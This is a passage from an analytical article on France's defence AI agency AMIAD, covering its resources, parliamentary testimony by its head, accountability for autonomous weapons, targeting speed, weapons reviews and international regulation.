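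He admitted that this approach was still untested in practice, and offered to return with documented results. He also called AMIAD's overall energy footprint fairly low, but that was before Asgard. Nvidia rates each eight-processor server at about 14 kilowatts, so 128 of them would draw nearly 2 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling.

Limited power was also a theme of the Military Talks, a defence event the ministry held in Paris on 10 February 2025 alongside the international AI Action Summit. The programme in the Ministère des Armées' *AI Action Summit* lists a panel on frugal AI with the head of the drone maker Parrot and a moderator from AMIAD. It also lists a discussion between Rondepierre and Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, on future military uses of AI and how to prepare for them.

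AMIAD also has a team, Sangria, that assesses the risks of algorithms before they go into defence systems. It examines the whole system around an algorithm, including whether people can supervise it and take back control. This is sensible, since AI often performs worse in conditions that differ from its training, and an enemy can try to cause such failures by planting false data.

### Whether the agency has enough

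In January 2025, Rondepierre said that he had enough money and people for his mission at that stage. He acknowledged that France could not spend as much as the United States or China, and that he could produce more with more resources, but he thought the ministry should first make good use of what it had.

The senators were much more pessimistic in July 2026, writing that France is not ready for robot warfare and that its forces are still far from scaling up AI as much as they need to. The French military has a few thousand drones, while Ukraine uses almost 15,000 a day. The original military programming law gave drones only 1.25 percent of its funds, and an update raised this to 1.92 percent. France planned to spend none of the 15.1 billion euros it obtained under SAFE, a European defence loan scheme, on AI or anti-drone defences.

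Both assessments can be right, because Rondepierre was speaking about one agency with about a hundred staff and the senators about all the armed forces. Most of what the senators found missing is equipment that AMIAD does not buy. An agency head was also unlikely to tell a public hearing that the minister had given him too little, while many of the senators' witnesses came from companies that would profit from larger orders. But the senators thought the main danger was slow doctrine and organisation rather than backward technology, which is close to Rondepierre's view that France had plenty of ideas and too little execution.

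The senators also report that AMIAD had 202 staff in March 2026, 29 of them researchers, compared with Rondepierre's earlier figure of 105. It had grown by about seven people a month since January 2025. At that pace it would have around 265 by the end of 2026, short of its target of 300.

Pendragon's funding is more of a worry. The ministry has funded the current experiments, but the senators heard that it had not settled how it might deploy the robots on a larger scale after 2027. The senators want the ministry to turn Pendragon into a full weapons programme.

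## Who is responsible when a weapon uses AI

Rondepierre thinks a commander is still responsible for what a drone fires at when nobody can reach it by radio. He told the deputies in January 2025 that engineers therefore have to give commanders the means to exercise that responsibility. He called this an absolute imperative, although no regulation requires it, and said he would have failed in his mission if AMIAD did not manage it.

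He added that AMIAD does not write the ministry's ethics of AI. The ministry has a defence ethics committee for that, which the armed forces minister set up in January 2020. The committee only gives advice, and the minister appoints its 18 members, who include officers, academics and a DGA adviser. AMIAD supplies it with technical expertise.

Rondepierre's own contribution is to keep developers close to users, a practice he takes from the technology industry. AMIAD's engineers and the forces are supposed to work out together how people will use a system, under whose command and in what circumstances. He said nobody in the ministry would accept a tool that commanders did not control.

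A tool that is nearly always right is harder to guard against than one that plainly disobeys. In its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), the Comité d'éthique de la défense warned that soldiers can come to trust a machine blindly, lose the ability to question its suggestions, and no longer want to take back control.

The Socialist deputy Sébastien Saint-Pasteur asked whether the ethics committee was enough, given how fast the technology was changing. Rondepierre was not sure it was for him to say, but he told the deputies that if they asked him about a system, he could show them concrete evidence of how his agency had applied the ethical rules to it. No deputy at the hearing named a system, and he did not describe what the evidence would be.

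The Comité d'éthique de la défense's second opinion on the subject, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, gives an idea of what to ask for. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale dates it to 12 February 2025, two weeks after the hearing. The opinion calls for each system to have defined uses and to be tested for them. It also calls for documents on the system's purpose, methods, training and test data, and who was responsible for what. Deputies could check most of that, at least behind closed doors.

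### The jammed drone

Rondepierre's main example is a drone that has to strike where jamming has cut its radio link. He described two ways of keeping a commander in charge. The commander can approve the decision to fire, which requires a working link at the moment of the strike. Or the commander can give the machine a clear order beforehand, setting the conditions under which it may fire and how it must behave. Rondepierre said the choice was not his to make.

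An order given beforehand still involves a good deal of human judgement, because an officer decides whether to send the drone, and where, when and against what kind of target. Armed forces already use some weapons this way. Phalanx, an automatic gun on American warships, detects, classifies and shoots at incoming threats without further human decisions once the crew has switched it on. An artillery shell cannot be called back either, but it goes where the officer aimed it, whereas the drone selects its own target.

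The commander cannot react to anything that happens after the link fails. Enemy soldiers may surrender, or an ambulance may stop beside a tank. An order can cover such cases only if the commander foresees them and the software recognises them. The ethics committee gave the example of an armed person with an adult's build and a child's face. Soldiers do not all resolve that situation in the same way, so it is hard to see what rule a programmer should write for it.

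**Illustration.** Suppose the drone's software recognises 90 percent of enemy vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for enemy ones. (These figures are invented.) In an area with 10 enemy vehicles and 200 civilian ones, it will on average pick out

- 10 × 0.9 = 9 enemy vehicles, and
- 200 × 0.01 = 2 civilian vehicles.

Two targets in eleven, or 18 percent, are then civilian. If the commander instead chooses an area with 10 enemy vehicles and 20 civilian ones, the expected number of civilian targets falls to 0.2, about 2 percent of all targets.

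The software is identical in both cases, so the conditions that commanders set can matter more for civilians than a modest improvement in the algorithm. But commanders can set them well only if they know the error rates and roughly who is in the area. Giving commanders "the means" of responsibility would have to include figures like these, measured in realistic conditions, because otherwise they would take the blame for a risk that nobody had explained to them.

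The commander may not deserve all the blame. Amnesty International's *Usage d'armes létales autonomes pilotées par l'IA* (2026) traces responsibility for a war crime from the company that designed the software, through the chain of command, to the political decision to adopt the weapon, and warns against leaving it all with the last people in the chain. Arthur Mensch of Mistral has said that customers' choices about using its technology are not the company's business, so he might not accept that the company shares responsibility.

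The ethics committee's view on this question is closer to Amnesty's than to Mensch's. It wants the ministry to define the responsibilities of manufacturers, programmers and the people who label training data, as well as users and commanders. Rondepierre said much less about developers, although AMIAD is one itself. His statement "I would have failed in my mission" describes a professional failure and leaves open what AMIAD would be held responsible for if its software caused an unlawful strike.

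### Fully and partially autonomous weapons

Whether France would allow the jammed drone depends on how one defines an autonomous weapon. In April 2019 Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said that "Terminator" would not march in the Bastille Day parade. The government has renounced the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ethics committee agrees and also opposes making or exporting them.

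It defines a fully autonomous weapon as one whose programming lets it change its own operating rules, beyond the limits its users set, and attack without a commander having assessed the situation. A partially autonomous weapon can also identify and attack a target by itself, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and assigned it the task, for a limited time and area and under set conditions. It must also have safeguards that stop it from exceeding its orders and stop commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on what happened.

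Rondepierre's drone is partially autonomous under this definition because the commander's order fixes the limits in advance, so the committee would permit it with the right safeguards. In a 2020 parliamentary report, two deputies, Gouttefarde and de Ganay, used a broader definition, which the jammed drone meets: a weapon that can choose and engage a target in a changing environment without human intervention. A paper in the Carnets du CAPS, published by the French foreign ministry, similarly treats autonomy as the ability to choose and attack a target without further human action.

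France gives up little by renouncing fully autonomous weapons, because its official definition excludes the weapons people are actually building. French diplomats have themselves described fully autonomous weapons, in this narrow sense, as systems that do not exist. There is a respectable reason for the narrow definition, since the broader one could also cover guns like Phalanx, which protect crews from missiles.

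The limits may also be hard to enforce. The committee admitted that a weapon that exceeded its orders might occasionally bring a military advantage, and that commanders might then accept this. It concluded that relying on users to behave well was not enough and that the limits needed technical or organisational guarantees.

Jamming makes several of those guarantees difficult. The committee's suggested options include constant communication, a way to recall the machine, and self-destruction if the link fails. Heavy jamming makes the first two impossible, and the third would destroy Rondepierre's drone just when its autonomy became useful. The committee is firmer that commanders must explicitly approve any new limits, however urgent the situation. Engineers must therefore build the drone to keep to its original orders or abandon the attack when it cannot contact a commander for approval. Reporting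 is also a problem, because a drone that explodes on its target cannot send back data afterward about what it hit.

French policy could also change. Theatrum Belli's *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat* describes how France first acquired drones but refused to arm them, then armed them when it saw how wars were developing. The article raises the question of how long the present limit on autonomy will last.

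At the hearing, the left-wing deputy Aurélien Saintoul raised the international talks on "killer robots". Rondepierre called them a caricatural example and said that AMIAD does not develop such technology but has to study it because adversaries may use it. The ethics committee also supports research into how to counter such weapons. His denial is credible if "killer robot" means a machine that rewrites its own rules. It is less credible under the 2020 deputies' definition, because AMIAD planned to demonstrate automated firing with Pendragon.

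### Speed and the time to decide

Speed can also remove people from a decision, even when the radio works. The deputy Catherine Hervieu told Rondepierre that Israeli operators reportedly spent very little time examining the targets their software suggested before ordering strikes. She asked what AMIAD had learned from this. He declined to comment on international events and instead spoke about the OODA loop, a military description of how a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts.

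He said that AI is supposed to shorten the loop, and that humans can no longer follow if its length approaches zero. But he denied that this was inevitable, because people decide how to design and use the tools. AMIAD works with the forces so that they can always make meaningful decisions.

In missile defence, however, the enemy largely determines that choice. A missile at Mach 5 covers roughly 1.7 kilometres a second near sea level, so a ship's crew that detects it 50 kilometres away has about half a minute to respond, and could lose the ship if a human had to approve every shot. A large group of fast drones coming from several directions is even harder to counter. *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022), from CREC, the army's research centre at Saint-Cyr, concludes that stopping such an attack requires far more than humans can perceive and think through. The ethics committee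 accepts that the armed forces must be able to automate some tasks in these conditions.

Rondepierre's claim is much stronger for planned air strikes, as in the Israeli case, because the attacker usually sets the pace. Hervieu called the Israeli system embedded AI, but software that proposes targets to an officer fits Rondepierre's category of operations AI, whose French name implies time for reflection. If operators approve its suggestions after a glance, they do so because someone decided to work that fast.

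The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026 shows how fast targeting with AI can be. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but each target could have received more attention, since many teams work at once and planners may have chosen targets long before. Ten teams, for example, would each have had about 14 minutes per target. General Dominique Luzeaux, who advises NATO on digital technology, said in March 2026 that AI was very widely used to choose targets in the conflict. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 7* (2026), he asks what data had trained the systems, what biases they had, and at what threshold an armed force should let AI play a large part in an attack.

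One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials cited in press reports blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say how much AI contributed. If the officials are right, human involvement did not prevent the error, because people ignored the warnings they had.

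This supports Rondepierre's emphasis on meaningful decisions rather than formal approval. The ethics committee wants officers to be free to doubt and overrule a system, and to check when they are unsure, "when possible". Checking takes time, so a force that takes this seriously will strike fewer targets in a day. AMIAD's engineers can help, for example by displaying the age of the intelligence or making warnings hard to dismiss. They cannot make a general accept the slower pace, and some in the ministry have wanted machines to do more. Emmanuel Chiva, who headed the DGA until November 2025, thought AI should let machines make decisions in real time and relieve people of dangerous or low-value tasks, according to Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l'ère de l'IA de défense*.

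### What engineers know about their systems

Rondepierre told the committee that it is an illusion to think these technologies escape their makers. He said the engineers who produce a system know exactly what effects it will have and can explain them.

This is the weakest of his claims. It holds for ordinary program code but not for systems that learn from examples, such as the outside models that AMIAD audits. The Comité d'éthique de la défense noted in 2021 that the statistical patterns such systems find often have no meaning for a human, so their results can be hard to explain. It also reported the Red Cross's concern that machine learning can be hard to predict. Engineers may know what they designed a system to do, and how it performed in tests, without knowing what it will do in a new situation.

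Tests can still put an upper limit on a system's error rate. Suppose a system has a true error rate *p* and engineers run *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. If the system makes no errors in 3,000 trials, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent.

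But the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Three thousand pictures taken in Brittany in summer provide little evidence of how well a system would work in snow. AMIAD's own Sangria team works on such risks, so Rondepierre may have overstated his case to reassure a worried deputy.

### Weapons reviews

The limits of testing matter legally because Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. France examines weapons at several stages of their lives, and again if an upgrade changes what they do.

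Rondepierre personally thinks that AI leaves this review intact but changes the kind of proof it requires. Engineers can test a shell by measuring its blast and how far shots land from the aiming point, but for a drone that recognises tanks they need error rates in many settings and evidence about the data it learned from. The Comité d'éthique de la défense broadly agrees. It says that AI is not itself a weapon, so a treaty could not ban it as one, but that some uses of it may be unlawful. It recommends adapting the review to AI and applying it from start to finish, above all where software identifies targets or opens fire.

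The distinction between the review and the proof may not hold in difficult cases. If nobody can produce good evidence of how a system will behave in a crowded town, the reviewers have to forbid its use there or accept weaker evidence than they would for a shell. Accepting weaker evidence would change the review in substance, even if the legal text stayed the same. Retraining adds to the work because new data can alter a system's behaviour. The ethics committee prefers weapons to do any further learning between missions, when people can check the results.

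### New rules

Geneviève Darrieussecq, a centrist deputy, asked whether international regulation was possible, and said it seemed a little illusory when states respect so few existing rules. Rondepierre replied that he was personally not certain more regulation was needed, but acknowledged that the international questions were outside his remit. He believed France could already do a lot with its existing rules.

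He also thought AI would be hard to control because it spreads so easily. Anyone can run powerful algorithms on an ordinary computer, he said, whereas nuclear weapons require mastery of a complex technology. The comparison holds for small programs, including ones that could guide a cheap drone, but less well for the largest models, which need many thousands of advanced processors.

He concluded that any new rules would probably govern how AI is used, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian uses. This is sensible because a government cannot recall software that people have already copied, but it can forbid its forces to use that software in certain ways. The same reasoning supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would also regulate use.

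The European Union's AI Act, which dates from June 2024, does not limit French weapons. It excludes AI systems for military, defence and national security purposes because those matters belong to the member states. Catherine Rimbert, a deputy from the Rassemblement national, had said that the EU bans autonomous drones that use AI to find and target people. Rondepierre correctly replied that defence falls outside such European rules, though he said this was subject to checking.

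The Act excludes only systems used *exclusively* for these purposes, so a language model that Mistral also sells to banks remains subject to the Act in its civilian uses. The ethics committee also worries about indirect effects. Civilian rules could enter the ministry's personnel or logistics software and hinder operations, or hold back European companies until the forces had only "other people's AI".

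The French government wants more international regulation than Rondepierre does. The armed forces ministry said in a written answer of March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Risques liés à l'usage de l'IA dans les systèmes militaires*) that France wants to ban fully autonomous weapons that cannot be guaranteed to comply with international law, and to regulate partially autonomous ones. A draft resolution in the Assemblée nationale would go further by asking the European Union to promote a legally binding treaty. Rondepierre was giving a personal opinion, and he told Saintoul that AMIAD advises on the technology but does not conduct the negotiations.

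France started those talks in 2013, under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text. The governments did not decide whether it would be binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted a binding text. The choice of definition will matter at least as much for France. A text that uses the French definition would leave the jammed drone lawful if it met the conditions for partial autonomy, but one that covers every weapon able to choose and attack a target alone could restrict or ban it.
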